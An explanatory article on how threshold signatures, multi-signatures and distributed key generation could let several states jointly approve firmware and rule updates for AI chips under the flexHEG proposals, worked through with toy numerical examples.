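# Threshold signatures and distributed key generation for jointly authorizing AI chip updates

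## How AI chips accept updates, and why several states might sign them together

A threshold signature scheme divides a signing key among n parties so that any k of them can sign a message together, but any smaller group cannot. The result looks like an ordinary digital signature, and anyone can check it against a single public key. Distributed key generation lets the parties create the divided key themselves, so no single party ever holds the whole key.

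AI governance researchers have proposed a new use for k-of-n approval, in which states that agree to limit AI development might require joint consent for any change to the code that governs AI accelerators, the specialized processors that train and run large AI models. Threshold signatures are one way to enforce such a rule, but a simpler way is to store every state's public key in the chip and have the chip count separate signatures. Both methods build on how a chip determines which code to run.

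### One update, from build to boot

Firmware is the low-level code that runs on a device and controls its basic functions. Suppose a manufacturer's engineers finish version 43 of the firmware for an AI chip. They compile it into a file of a few megabytes and compute the file's hash, a fingerprint that is 32 bytes long under the common SHA-256 function. Changing a single bit of the file produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

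The manufacturer then signs the hash. It holds a private key, which is a secret number, and a matching public key, which it can give to anyone. The signing procedure turns the hash and the private key into a digital signature. The checking procedure uses the hash, the signature and the public key to determine whether the signature is valid. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key. The file and its signature can therefore be sent even over an insecure channel, because someone who alters the file cannot produce a signature to match.

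The chip checks the update at start-up. Its root of trust, a small part fixed at manufacture, runs before any firmware and has access to the manufacturer's public key. It hashes the file again, checks the signature, and hands over control only if the check passes. Engineers call this secure boot. Each stage can check the next in the same way, and *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a chain running from the bootloader through the operating system to the applications. An operator can easily modify or replace ordinary software, but a device with secure boot runs only firmware that the manufacturer signed, barring a physical attack on the check itself (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-center accelerator, already has the main pieces, including keys that the manufacturer fuses onto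 the chip and a boot process that verifies signed firmware (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

Version 42's signature stays valid even after engineers find a security hole in that version, so checking signatures alone would not stop the chip from running it. With rollback protection, the chip stores a number in secure memory and runs only firmware with a higher version number. While the stored number is 41, version 42 starts normally. Once the chip has moved to version 43 and raised the stored number to 42, version 42 no longer boots, even though its signature is still valid.

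### A toy key pair

The link between a private and a public key is a calculation that is easy in one direction and hard in the other. Take successive powers of 2 and keep only the remainder after division by 23. The results run 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1, and then repeat, so the cycle has 11 steps. Let the private key be 7. The public key is then the seventh entry, since

2^7 = 128 = 5 × 23 + 13,

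which leaves 13. Exponents behave like hours on an eleven-hour clock: step 12 lands on the same value as step 1.

Multiplying two public values adds the private numbers behind them. The third entry is 8 and the fourth is 16, and 8 × 16 = 128 leaves a remainder of 13 again, which is the entry for 3 + 4 = 7. Threshold schemes rely on this property throughout, because it lets parties compute the public value for a sum of private numbers while each keeps its own number secret.

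Anyone can reverse the toy calculation by trying all 11 steps, but real systems use groups with something like 2^256 elements. Wang and colleagues calculate that trying every 256-bit key would take about 6 × 10^47 years if each of eight billion people ran a 128-core, 3 GHz processor that tested one key per clock cycle. They assume exhaustive search is the only attack, but for keys of this kind, known methods of reversing the step need only about the square root of that effort, roughly 2^128 operations. That would still take some 3.5 billion years at the same rate. A large enough quantum computer could reverse the step much faster, which is why Petrie and Aarne would prefer quantum-resistant signatures.

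### The flexHEG proposal

Secure boot protects whatever rules the firmware contains, and a group of researchers has proposed using it to hold states to an agreement. Their three-part series of April 2025, commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, describes flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. The overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), describes a tamper-proof enclosure that holds each AI chip with a second, smaller processor. This guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can observe the data and instructions passing between them. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device wipes its secret keys and may also blow microscopic fuses that ruin the AI chip. The design would be open source, so every party could look for backdoors.

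The guarantee processor could do two jobs. It could produce signed statements about past work, for example that a model took less than an agreed amount of computation to train, without revealing anything else about the model. It could also enforce a ruleset by refusing to let the AI chip run a forbidden workload. The rules for both jobs have to change as AI changes, so the processor must accept updates. Some would replace the firmware. Others, called policy updates, would change the parameters that the firmware enforces, such as a limit on training computation. Petrie and Aarne suggest that changing the whole system might require a supermajority, while moving a parameter within a preset range might require a smaller majority.

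An ordinary chip accepts updates signed with its manufacturer's key, and the customer agrees to this by buying the chip. Between rival states, the same arrangement would give one side complete authority over the other side's machines. The holder of a sole key could sign lenient rules for its own data centers and strict ones for everyone else's. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the example of a ruleset that throttles a type of chip or model which mainly one state uses, perhaps to force a leading developer to share its technology. A manufacturer is hardly more neutral, since it must obey the laws of its home country. A sole key is also a security risk, because anyone who steals it gains everything it controls.

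According to Ansari, the main objection to chips that an authority can disable remotely is political rather than technical. Control would rest with a few chip-producing states, at present mostly the United States. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which proposals for AI treaties often take as their model, has no power to shut down a member's nuclear plant remotely. Giving the key to a neutral body would solve the problem, but Petrie and colleagues assume that one acceptable to all the major powers is extremely difficult to find or create, which leaves joint approval as the remaining option.

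### Approval, expiry and extension

Aarne and Petrie sketch a basic configuration for an agreement that chips enforce. The approvers would be a small set of major states or blocs, whose public keys go into the guarantee processor at assembly. All of them must sign any new ruleset, so k equals n and each has a veto. Every update has an expiry date, three months ahead in their example, which a clock on the device tracks. A smaller fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, can sign an extension of the current ruleset.

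Requiring unanimity makes abuse difficult, but it also lets the approver least worried about a danger block a rule against it. A larger group is more likely to include an unworried approver and takes longer to agree. Aarne and Petrie consider voting as an alternative, with any k of n votes enough to change the rules, and expect major states to insist on enough votes to block a change alone. They put that number at n − k, but it should be n − k + 1. With five votes and a threshold of four, for example, a state needs two votes to block a change, because the other four votes can pass it if the state has only one. Smaller states might share a seat as a bloc.

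The expiry date is needed because rollback protection only stops a device from returning to an older version. Without a deadline, an owner who disliked a stricter ruleset could stay on the old one indefinitely. Aarne and Petrie would start with short lifetimes of perhaps a month, while engineers are still finding bugs, and lengthen them as the firmware becomes more stable. Petrie and Aarne describe another way to force updates, in which the device periodically needs a new license that sets the lowest version it may run. Approvers could deliver these licenses by any channel, including to machines with no internet connection.

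On expiry, the guarantee processor blocks the AI chip until it receives a valid update. The gentler option is to fall back on a restrictive baseline ruleset that nobody can revoke. This ruleset might allow any computation on a small cluster with little network bandwidth to the outside, or certain workloads that the authorities had previously approved. Aarne and Petrie consider this option very challenging for early versions of the hardware. The approvers also could not patch a flaw in the baseline ruleset without the cooperation of the chips' users.

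If negotiations fail, lockdown threatens every participant's AI industry. An approver could refuse to sign until it wins concessions. One that had secretly learned to circumvent the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign in order to disable its rivals' chips. The extension rule is meant to prevent this, but it creates another problem. All the approvers could sign a stricter ruleset, and one of them could also secretly sign an extension of the old one for use in its own data centers. The chips there have no way to detect that a newer ruleset exists.

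No threshold removes both dangers. If an extension needs e signatures out of n, then e approvers can secretly prolong the old rules, and n − e + 1 can force them to lapse. With five approvers and e = 1, one state can cheat alone, but a lockdown takes all five. With e = 4, cheating takes four states and a lockdown takes two. With a majority rule, e = 3, each takes three. If there are only three approvers, a majority rule lets any two coerce the third. Aarne and Petrie suggest additional measures, such as having chips prove remotely which version they run, but leave open how to prevent double signing altogether.

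The same paper questions whether states should choose enforcement at all. It argues that an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable, provided it could deal with the risks. If one state gets around an enforced ruleset, its rivals stay bound and the cheating state gains a long lead, whereas under a verification agreement the rivals can respond as soon as they detect the breach. Verification also doesn't require forced updates, because each signed statement shows which version of the guarantees it refers to. Joint signing would therefore matter most under enforcement, which its own proponents consider the less stable form of agreement.

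### How far the hardware has come

FlexHEG is still a proposal, and its timetable has slipped. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) forecast "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025 if research efforts were consolidated. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne gave 2027 as the target for large-scale deployment, but mentioned only one existing prototype, a device that measures power use. They estimated that hardware built into the accelerator would take longer, with one to four years to change the leading chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to drop out of frontier work. On those estimates, if a manufacturer began in December 2026, the transition would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. Retrofitted parts, such as a modified network card, could arrive sooner but might be easier for an attacker to separate from the chip.

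Ansari's survey of April 2026 rates twenty hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale. It places FlexHEG's verifiable claims on the third step, "requires R&D", which covers ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. The survey's closest mechanism to joint update approval is a scheme in which several governments must sign before a large training run can start. Ansari places it on the lowest step, "speculative". No prototype of that scheme existed, and nobody had settled how to manage the keys or what to do when a signatory fails to respond. The H100's existing security features are designed to protect cloud customers from one another, and they do not defend the processor against an owner who attacks it physically. This lack of physical protection is the larger gap, because checking several signatures instead of one is a modest addition to secure boot, while no one has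 shown an enclosure for AI accelerators that would withstand a state that holds the chips.

Most treaty designers have not relied on such hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that seven include on-site inspectors, but only three include licensing through chip firmware.

The measures closest to adoption are simpler and serve national export controls. *Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, September 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, assessed ways to verify a chip's location. It concluded that a location verification system was affordable, at a "non-trivial cost", and would generate useful leads on smuggling, but had significant shortcomings that had received too little attention. The Chip Security Act, a US bill to require location checks, was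 still under consideration in November. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, the American semiconductor industry's trade association had called the bill's tracking mandates "potentially infeasible", while Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could meet the mandates.

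## One shared signing key compared with a list of separate signatures

The shared key in a threshold signature scheme rests on a method for dividing secrets that is older than most of modern cryptography.

### Dividing a secret

Physical locks are impractical for enforcing threshold rules. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. Each group of five needs a different lock that none of its members can open, so the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist must carry 252 keys. Shamir instead splits a secret into shares that are points on a polynomial curve.

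To let any two of three holders recover a secret, a dealer picks a straight line whose height at x = 0 is the secret and gives each holder a different point on the line, other than the one at x = 0. Any two points determine the line, but a single point leaves its slope unknown. Requiring three holders takes a parabola, and requiring k holders takes a polynomial of degree k − 1 with random coefficients. The arithmetic is modulo a prime, meaning that numbers wrap around to zero when they reach that prime, so every share is a whole number in a fixed range.

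Take the toy private key 7 on its eleven-hour clock, and let the random slope be 3. The line is f(x) = 7 + 3x, and the three shares are

f(1) = 10, f(2) = 13 → 2, f(3) = 16 → 5.

To recover the key, the holders multiply their shares by weights and add the results. The weights depend only on which holders take part. For holders 1 and 3 they are 3/(3 − 1) and 1/(1 − 3), or 3/2 and −1/2. Dividing by 2 on this clock means multiplying by 6, because 2 × 6 = 12 lands on 1. The weights are therefore 18 → 7 and −6 → 5, and

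7 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 95 = 8 × 11 + 7,

which leaves the key, 7. Holders 1 and 2 would use the weights 2 and 10 and reach 40, which also leaves 7.

Holder 1's share shows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. If the key were 0, the slope would be 10. If the key were 1, the slope would be 9, and so on up to a key of 10 and a slope of 0. Each of the eleven possible keys fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all eleven remain equally likely. More computing power doesn't help, because the share alone contains no information about the key. An attacker could still try to calculate the key from the matching public key, which everyone can see, so the system also relies on that calculation being hard.

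### From a rebuilt key to a threshold signature

Shamir's example was a company that signs its checks digitally. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one share of the key, and a signing device accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the check and then destroys the key. The device stores no secret between uses, so Shamir saw no need to protect it against inspection. But it holds the whole key during signing, so anyone who has tampered with it can keep a copy and sign alone from then on. A company can perhaps find a device that all its executives trust, but rival states would have to agree on whose device to use and who guards it.

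In a threshold signature scheme, no single machine holds the whole private key. The key exists only as n shares, and any k holders can produce a signature that passes the ordinary check against one joint public key. An attacker who controls fewer than k holders cannot sign a message unless enough other holders take part to reach k, no matter how many earlier signatures the attacker has seen. The key also stays divided while the holders sign. *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography*, the project page of the US standards institute NIST, makes this property central and says that the conventional algorithm should be able to verify a signature made this way.

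The weights let the holders sign without rebuilding the key. In a Schnorr signature, a common type, the signer derives a number called the challenge from the message, multiplies it by the private key and adds a nonce, a secret random number used only once. Suppose the challenge is 4. Leaving out the nonce, a single signer with the key 7 would compute 7 × 4 = 28 → 6. Holder 1 instead multiplies its weight, its share and the challenge, 7 × 10 × 4 = 280 → 5, and holder 3 does the same, 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 → 1. These add up to the same 6, and neither holder has seen the key. Without a nonce, anyone who saw holder 1's contribution could work out its share by dividing by the weight and the challenge, so each holder must hide its contribution with a nonce. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues specify a complete scheme of this kind in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round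 Schnorr Signatures*.

### The flexHEG pseudocode

The flexHEG proposal uses a list of separate signatures. Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for a function that takes a firmware file, a list of signatures labeled with the signers' names, a table of authorized signers and their public keys, and the required number of signers, k. The function hashes the file and starts an empty set of valid signers. It goes through the signatures one at a time, skipping any whose signer is missing from the table or already in the set. It checks each remaining signature against that signer's public key and adds the name to the set if the signature is valid. The function accepts the update once the set holds k names, and rejects it if the list ends before then.

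Suppose k is 3, the authorized signers are A to E, and a file arrives with six signatures: a valid one from A, a copy of it, one from an unknown F, a corrupted one from B, a valid one from B, and a valid one from D. The function counts A once, ignores the copy and F's signature, rejects B's corrupted signature but accepts the valid one, and approves the file when it counts D as the third signer.

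The pseudocode leaves some details for an engineer to settle. The function hashes only the file, so the signatures cover an expiry date or version number only if it is inside that file. The function also recognizes duplicates by name, not by key, so a state whose key is in the table under two names would count twice. That would be a serious error under a treaty that gives each state one vote, but it would be a simple way to implement a treaty that gives a large state two votes.

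The function has no shared private key, so it does not implement a threshold signature as defined above. Cryptographers sometimes use the term more broadly. In *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, Boneh and Komlo classify a list of separate signatures as the "trivial" kind of accountable threshold signature and say it is widely used, for example in Bitcoin transactions that need several signers.

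### MuSig2, where everyone signs

Some schemes let signers keep separate keys while the chip checks a single shared key. In MuSig2, each signer creates its own key pair, and anyone can combine the public keys into one aggregate key. The signers then exchange messages in two rounds to produce one ordinary Schnorr signature. Someone checking it cannot tell how many parties signed. The Bitcoin specification, *MuSig2 for BIP340-compatible Multi-Signatures*, accepts the same public keys that signers use for individual signatures.

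MuSig2 requires all n signers to sign. Nick, Ruffing and Seurin's *MuSig2* contrasts this with FROST, which allows any k of n to sign. Giving up that flexibility lets MuSig2's signers create their keys without talking to one another, which FROST's signers cannot do.

Multiplying the public keys together to combine them is insecure, as the toy numbers show. State A publishes 13, the public value of its private key 7. State B waits for this, picks the private number 5, whose public value is 9, and publishes 6 as its own key. The product is 13 × 6 = 78, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23. B knows the private number behind 9, so B can sign for both states alone. MuSig2 prevents this by raising each public key to a power that depends on a hash of that key and the whole list of keys. B then can't choose a key that cancels A's, because changing B's key also changes the powers.

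| | Key rebuilt from shares | Threshold signature | Separate-signature list | MuSig2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole key in one place | At every signing | Never, if the holders created it jointly | No shared key | Never |
| Possible rules | Any k of n | Any k of n | Anything the chip can compute | All n |
| Keys in the chip | 1 | 1 | n | 1 |
| Signatures to check | 1 | 1 | k | 1 |
| Signature identifies the signers | No | No | Yes | Yes, since all must sign |
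| Signers must interact | They bring their shares together | Yes, in FROST | No | Yes |
| Replacing a holder | New shares | New shares | New list in the chip | New key in the chip |

### How much a shared key saves

The main argument for a shared key is that chips are hard to change once they leave the factory. A joint public key takes up one slot in the root of trust and stays the same when the holders of its shares change. Each update needs one signature, however many states hold shares.

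A shared key saves slots, but a chip can get most of that saving in other ways. It could store only a hash of the list of public keys and have every update carry the list itself. In *Accountable Multi-Signatures with Constant Size Public Keys*, Boneh, Partap and Waters construct schemes in which the verifier stores one short key and can still identify exactly who signed. In two of these schemes, the signers create their keys separately. The schemes rely on pairings, a more elaborate kind of elliptic-curve arithmetic, which the chip would have to support. Aarne and Petrie have a handful of approvers in mind, and a modern accelerator can easily handle five public keys.

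A shared key also means checking one signature instead of three or five. A network with thousands of signers needs that reduction, but a treaty among a few blocs probably doesn't. For such a treaty, the advantage of a shared key is compatibility, because boot code that can check one manufacturer's signature can check a joint signature of the same type without modification. If states could not alter a chip's boot code but could choose the public key that the factory burns in, they could get joint control with a threshold signature but not with a list of separate signatures.

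When holders change, a dealer can issue new shares of an unchanged secret by drawing a new polynomial with the same value at zero, as Shamir pointed out. Separate keys lack this property. Boneh, Partap and Rotem explain in *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures* that a thief who learns one signer's key can forge that signer's signatures for as long as verifiers accept the old public key. But Petrie and Aarne's design already lets an update replace the list of authorized signers, and its chips would need a new update or an extension every few months anyway. A shared key would therefore mostly help chips that have missed updates, such as those in a warehouse, which would still trust the old list.

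The holders of a joint key can change without any change to the chip, but this also means an inspector cannot tell from the chip which states approve updates or how many must agree. A list of separate keys on the chip would show both. With a joint public key, the inspector could not tell a 5-of-5 key from a key that one state holds alone. The states that took part in creating the key would have their own evidence of how they divided it, but a smaller state that only buys the chips would have to trust their account.

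### Finding out who signed

If a ruleset appears that nobody admits to approving, a list of separate signatures shows who signed it. Petrie and Aarne observe that it is trivial to prove that a stakeholder signed an update, because one can show the signature, but that proving it did not sign would probably take evidence from every device that holds its key. An ordinary threshold signature rules out the easy proof as well, because it does not show which stakeholders signed. Under a 3-of-5 rule there are ten possible groups of signers and each state belongs to six of them, so a state that did not sign cannot use the signature to clear itself.

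Writing the signers' names into the message does not prove who signed, because the group could lie, as Boneh, Partap and Rotem point out. States A, B and C could sign a ruleset that lists C, D and E as its approvers, and the signature would be valid. Records of the signing session are not much better as evidence. In FROST, the coordinator that relays the messages can identify who took part by checking each holder's contribution against a public value for that holder's share. But three states that sign in secret can run their own coordinator and keep no records.

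Under Boneh and Komlo's definition, an accountable threshold signature itself identifies everyone who took part in signing, and no group of signers can make it identify a different group. This takes little space, since four bits are enough to distinguish ten groups. The larger drawback is that the chip must run a different verification procedure, so the shared key no longer works with unmodified boot code.

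Boneh and Komlo also designed an intermediate form called TAPS for organizations that want to hide the signers from the public but not from themselves. The signers make an accountable signature, encrypt it, and attach a zero-knowledge proof that lets anyone check that the encrypted signature is valid without decrypting it. Anyone with the secret tracing key can decrypt the signature and identify the signers, and several parties could share that key. This might appeal to states that want to vote privately but still be able to investigate abuse. However, TAPS is less compact. With five holders, the simpler of its two efficient versions has a public key of 14 group elements and a signature of 24 numbers, whereas three separate Schnorr signatures contain six numbers.

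Accountability also seems to conflict with replacing shares, because the chip must link a signature to a particular holder even after that holder's secret has changed. Boneh, Partap and Rotem published the first schemes that allow both. In one of them, all n holders share an ordinary joint key, whose public part stays in the verifier permanently. In each period, the holders create fresh accountable keys and use the joint key to sign the new public key. Every signed message includes the period's public key, the joint signature on that key, and an accountable signature on the message.

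A treaty could use the same layering without the advanced cryptography. The joint key would sign a list of the states' separate public keys for the coming quarter, and the chip would check that one signature and then count the states' signatures as before. The chip would keep a permanent key, and each approval would name its signers. In the published scheme, an attacker who obtains enough secrets within one period can sign forever, because the verifier cannot tell when a signature was made. A guarantee processor with a trustworthy clock could limit the damage by rejecting expired lists. However, every state would have to take part in a joint signing session each quarter, so one absent state could block the next list.

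### Rules, algorithms and meetings

Dividing a key also fixes how many holders must sign. The degree of the polynomial determines this number, k, so the holders cannot require three signers for one update and five for another with the same key. If k is three, any three holders can sign anything with the key. A chip that counts separate signatures can apply a different k to each type of update, and Boneh, Partap and Waters note that a verifier who sees the signers can enforce weighted votes or more complicated policies.

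Weighted shares answer part of this objection. Shamir suggested giving a company's president three shares, each vice-president two and each other executive one, so that any combination holding three shares could sign a check. Weighting can also give some holders a veto. Suppose two large blocs hold three shares each, four smaller states hold one each, and k is 8. The blocs need any two of the smaller states to reach 8. If either bloc refuses, the remaining holders have only seven shares and cannot sign. However, the weights are invisible to the chip, and changing them means issuing new shares to everyone, while a list only needs an edit to the weight recorded for a signer.

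A shared key also requires all its holders to use the same algorithm. Connolly and colleagues assume that FROST's participants have already agreed on the mathematical group and hash function. States may find it hard to agree. China has its own national signature standard, SM2, and might not want its veto to depend on an American one. With a list, each state could in principle sign with the algorithm it trusts, although the chip would need code to check every algorithm, and a break in one would let an attacker forge that state's vote. The flexHEG pseudocode calls a single checking function for all signers, so it would need a small extension to support this.

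Signers on a list also don't need to exchange messages with one another. An official can sign the file on an isolated machine, and another state can add its signature two weeks later. In FROST, the chosen signers first send out commitments to their nonces, then receive the message and one another's commitments, and only then return their contributions. If one of them drops out partway through, that session produces no signature. The delay is tolerable for an update every three months, and some threshold schemes avoid the exchange. In threshold BLS, which is based on pairings, each holder sends one contribution and anyone can combine them, but the chip would again need to be able to check pairing-based signatures.

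### The same agreement, built both ways

Suppose five approvers, A to E, use Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration. All five must sign a new ruleset, and a majority (any three) can extend the current one.

With a list, the chip stores five public keys and two signature thresholds, 5 for new rulesets and 3 for extensions. Each state guards one private key and uses it for both purposes. A new ruleset arrives with five signatures, and an extension arrives with three.

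The states need two shared keys, a 5-of-5 key for rulesets and a 3-of-5 key for extensions, and each state guards one share of each. The chip stores two public keys and checks one signature per update. When an update is signed with the extension key, the chip must accept only a later expiry date for the version it is already running. Otherwise, three states could use that key to install new rules. For the 5-of-5 key, the states could use MuSig2 and avoid having to generate a key jointly, but the aggregate key in the chip would then have to change whenever an approver changed.

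If F takes over D's seat, the list design requires all five current approvers to sign an update that replaces D's public key with F's. Under the shared design, the chip stays the same, but all five holders must cooperate to pass on the 5-of-5 key. D can obstruct its own removal under either design. The extension key is more exposed because any three holders have enough shares to pass it on. They could give the whole key to a single state without any chip detecting the change. Three states on a list could also give away their private keys, but the resulting signatures would still identify those three states, and the approvers could remove their keys from the list.

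Losing a key causes the same problem in both designs. If fire destroys E's signing hardware and E has no backup, extensions continue but nobody can approve new rules, including a rule that would replace E's key. The states could guard against this by letting any four of them replace a lost key. With a list of separate signatures, this exception adds a third signature threshold to the rules. The shared design needs a third joint key, which the states must create before any key is lost, and which gives them five more shares to protect.

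## Creating a shared key that no one ever holds whole

Shamir's scheme starts with a dealer who knows the secret and hands out shares of it. Connolly and colleagues describe setting up FROST this way and say the holders must trust the dealer to choose the key with good randomness, keep it confidential, and delete it after sending out the shares.

The holders cannot check any of this. A dealer that keeps a copy of the key can sign any ruleset alone, without the joint approval a treaty requires, for as long as chips trust the joint public key. Its signatures would look the same as those the holders make together. Rival states could watch engineers destroy the dealer's machine, but that would not prove that nobody had copied the key earlier. Bad randomness is just as hard to detect, because a dealer could derive the key from a short password and the result would still look random.

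### Checking a share on arrival

A dealer can also hand out bad shares. The line 7 + 3x gives three holders the shares 10, 2 and 5. If the dealer sends holder 3 the share 6 instead of 5, holders 1 and 2 can still recover the key, 7. But holders 1 and 3 get 7 × 10 + 5 × 6 = 100, which is 1 on the eleven-hour clock instead of 7, so their joint signatures would fail. They might not discover this until holder 2 is absent, possibly years later.

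Verifiable secret sharing (VSS) lets each holder check its share on arrival. In Paul Feldman's version from 1987, the dealer publishes the public value of every coefficient of the polynomial. For 7 + 3x, these commitments are 13 (from 2^7) and 8 (from 2^3). Multiplying public values adds the private numbers behind them, so anyone can calculate the public value of the share at point x as 13 × 8^x. For holder 3,

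13 × 8^3 = 6656 = 289 × 23 + 9,

which leaves 9. The correct share, 5, also has the public value 9, because 2^5 = 32. The false share, 6, has the public value 18, so the holder rejects it.

The check works only if all the holders see the same commitments. Otherwise, a dealer could give each holder a point on a different line, with matching commitments, and every check would pass. Connolly and colleagues therefore require the holders to stop if their copies of the commitments differ.

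### Every party as a dealer

VSS lets parties detect bad shares, but the dealer still knows the key. In distributed key generation (DKG), each party picks a random number and acts as the dealer for it, and the joint key is the sum of these numbers. Torben Pedersen built such a protocol from Feldman's method in 1991. Suppose states A, B and C want a 2-of-3 key and take the points x = 1, 2 and 3.

1. Each state picks a random polynomial of degree k − 1, which here is a line.
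2. It publishes a commitment to each coefficient.
3. It privately sends each other state the value of its line at that state's point.
4. It checks every share it receives against the sender's commitments.
5. If a share fails, the recipient complains publicly and the sender must publish the disputed share. The others drop the sender's contribution if the published share fails too, if the sender stays silent, or if at least k parties complain.
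6. Each state adds up its valid shares. Anyone can multiply the commitments to the constant terms to get the joint public key.

| | Secret line | Commitments | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 2 + x | 4, 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| State B | 4 + 5x | 16, 9 | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| State C | 1 + 8x | 2, 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Combined | 7 + 3x | 13, 8 | 10 | 2 | 5 |

The shares and the lines combine by addition modulo 11, and the commitments by multiplication modulo 23. This gives the same key and three shares that a dealer would have produced, but no machine calculated 2 + 4 + 1. State A knows its own 2 and holds one point on each of the other two lines, but a single point on a line is consistent with every possible constant term.

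Suppose B sends C a 7 instead of an 8. C calculates 16 × 9^3 and gets a remainder of 3, but the public value of 7 is 13, so C complains. If B then publishes the correct 8, C uses it and the protocol continues. If B refuses, A and C drop its contribution, so the joint line becomes 3 + 9x and the public key becomes 8. B no longer influences the key's value, but it can still vote because the points A and C already sent it give it a valid share of this key.

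### Skewing the key

The party that publishes its commitments last can influence the joint key. If C waits for A and B to publish theirs, it can privately try about a million lines and publish the commitments for one that makes the joint public key begin with twenty zero bits. C doesn't learn the private key, because it doesn't know the numbers behind 4 and 16, but the key is no longer uniformly random.

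The parties can prevent this search by publishing hashes of their commitments before revealing the commitments themselves. But C can still compare the joint key with its contribution, which is 13, to the joint key without it, which is 4 × 16 = 64 → 18. If C prefers an even key, it can send A a false share, ignore A's complaint and let the others throw out its contribution. About half of all real public keys are even, so C gets its preference three times out of four instead of half the time. *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems* (Gennaro, Jarecki, Krawczyk and Rabin, 2007) showed that an attacker who controls a few parties can skew keys this way in Pedersen's protocol, which was already in wide use.

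Their repair hides the contributions until the list of contributors is final. A party first commits to each coefficient a by publishing 2^a × h^b, where b is a second random number and h is a group element whose exponent nobody knows. Every possible a has some b that would give the same result, so the commitment reveals nothing about a. The parties publish the plain values, 2^a, only after settling all complaints. If C then refuses to publish its values, A and B can still recover its number, so C can no longer withdraw its contribution. They pool the shares that C sent them, 9 and 6, and apply the weights for holders 1 and 2 to get 2 × 9 + 10 × 6 = 78, which leaves a remainder of 1, C's number.

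Rebuilding a missing contribution takes an extra round of messages and requires k cooperative parties. A 3-of-5 group can therefore tolerate two defectors, but a 5-of-5 group, as in the flexHEG configuration for new rulesets, can't tolerate any. Katz reports in *Round-Optimal Fully Secure Distributed Key Generation* that most recent protocols for networks with reliable deadlines let a single party either bias the key or prevent the group from creating one. Avoiding both weaknesses requires an honest majority, and Katz proves that no one-round protocol can produce an unbiased key. With an honest majority, the protocol in *Adaptively Secure, Universally Composable Distributed Generation of Discrete-Logarithm Based Keys* is guaranteed to finish in three rounds, even against an attacker who chooses which parties to corrupt as it runs.

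For some signature schemes, the skew does little harm. Gennaro and colleagues proved that Pedersen's simpler protocol is secure enough for threshold Schnorr signatures, because anyone who could forge them could also calculate private keys from public ones. Intuitively, the skew matters little because no sizable set of keys in these groups is weaker than the rest. If one key in a thousand were easy to break, an attacker could multiply any public key by the public values of known numbers until the product was an easy key, break that key, and subtract the known number to get the original private key. But the security proof is less tight than for unbiased keys, so a designer who wants the same proven margin needs larger numbers.

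Bitcoin is an exception because its public keys can contain a hidden commitment to an alternative rule for spending the money. Ruffing and Nick warn in *ChillDKG* that a malicious participant could build such a rule into the joint key and later spend the money without the others. Their protocol adjusts the key to prevent this. A chip that uses the joint key only to check signatures doesn't have this weakness, but its designers should avoid giving the key's value any other meaning.

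### Rogue contributions

If there are fewer than k honest parties to check its shares, a party that publishes last can cancel out the others' contributions, which is much worse than skewing the key. MuSig2 guards against this attack. Suppose A and C are creating a 2-of-2 key, and A has published 4 as the commitment to its constant term. C then publishes 8 without knowing the private number behind it. This makes the joint public key 9, which is the public value of C's private number 5.

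C still has to send A a share that passes the check, so it picks the share first, say 9, whose public value is 6. It then works backwards to a slope commitment of 18, because 8 × 18 = 144, which leaves a remainder of 6. A's check succeeds, and C knows the whole joint key. With two honest recipients, C would need valid points at two places on its line. Those points would determine the number behind 8, which C can't calculate in a group of realistic size. For a 5-of-5 key, a single state could therefore deceive four honest ones.

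To prevent this, each party must prove that it knows the number behind its contribution. This proof of possession is an ordinary signature made with the party's constant term as the private key, so C can't produce one for a number it doesn't know. In ChillDKG, each party signs its position in the list of participants, so one party can't submit another's proof as its own.

Komlo and Goldberg's original FROST paper, from 2020, adds such proofs to Pedersen's protocol. The result, known as PedPop, takes two rounds and works for any k up to n. It drops the complaint step, so a party that receives a bad share aborts. The last party to act can still skew the key, which is acceptable because PedPop has a security proof for use with FROST. Ruffing and Nick warn against combining ChillDKG, which builds on PedPop, with any threshold scheme other than FROST without a separate analysis.

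### Agreeing on the outcome

PedPop assumes that its users already have private channels and a way to agree on what happened. Without that agreement, one malicious party can ruin the key even if the honest parties calculate everything correctly. Suppose C sends A an invalid share and B a valid one. A aborts, while B sees nothing wrong and reports success. In Ruffing and Nick's Bitcoin example, B then sends money to the joint key and can never spend it without C's help.

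On a chip, the same mistake would give C a veto. If B told the factory to burn in the public key, only B and C would hold working shares, so every update would need C's consent despite the supposed 2-of-3 threshold. With rulesets that expire after three months, C could lock every chip carrying the key by refusing to sign.

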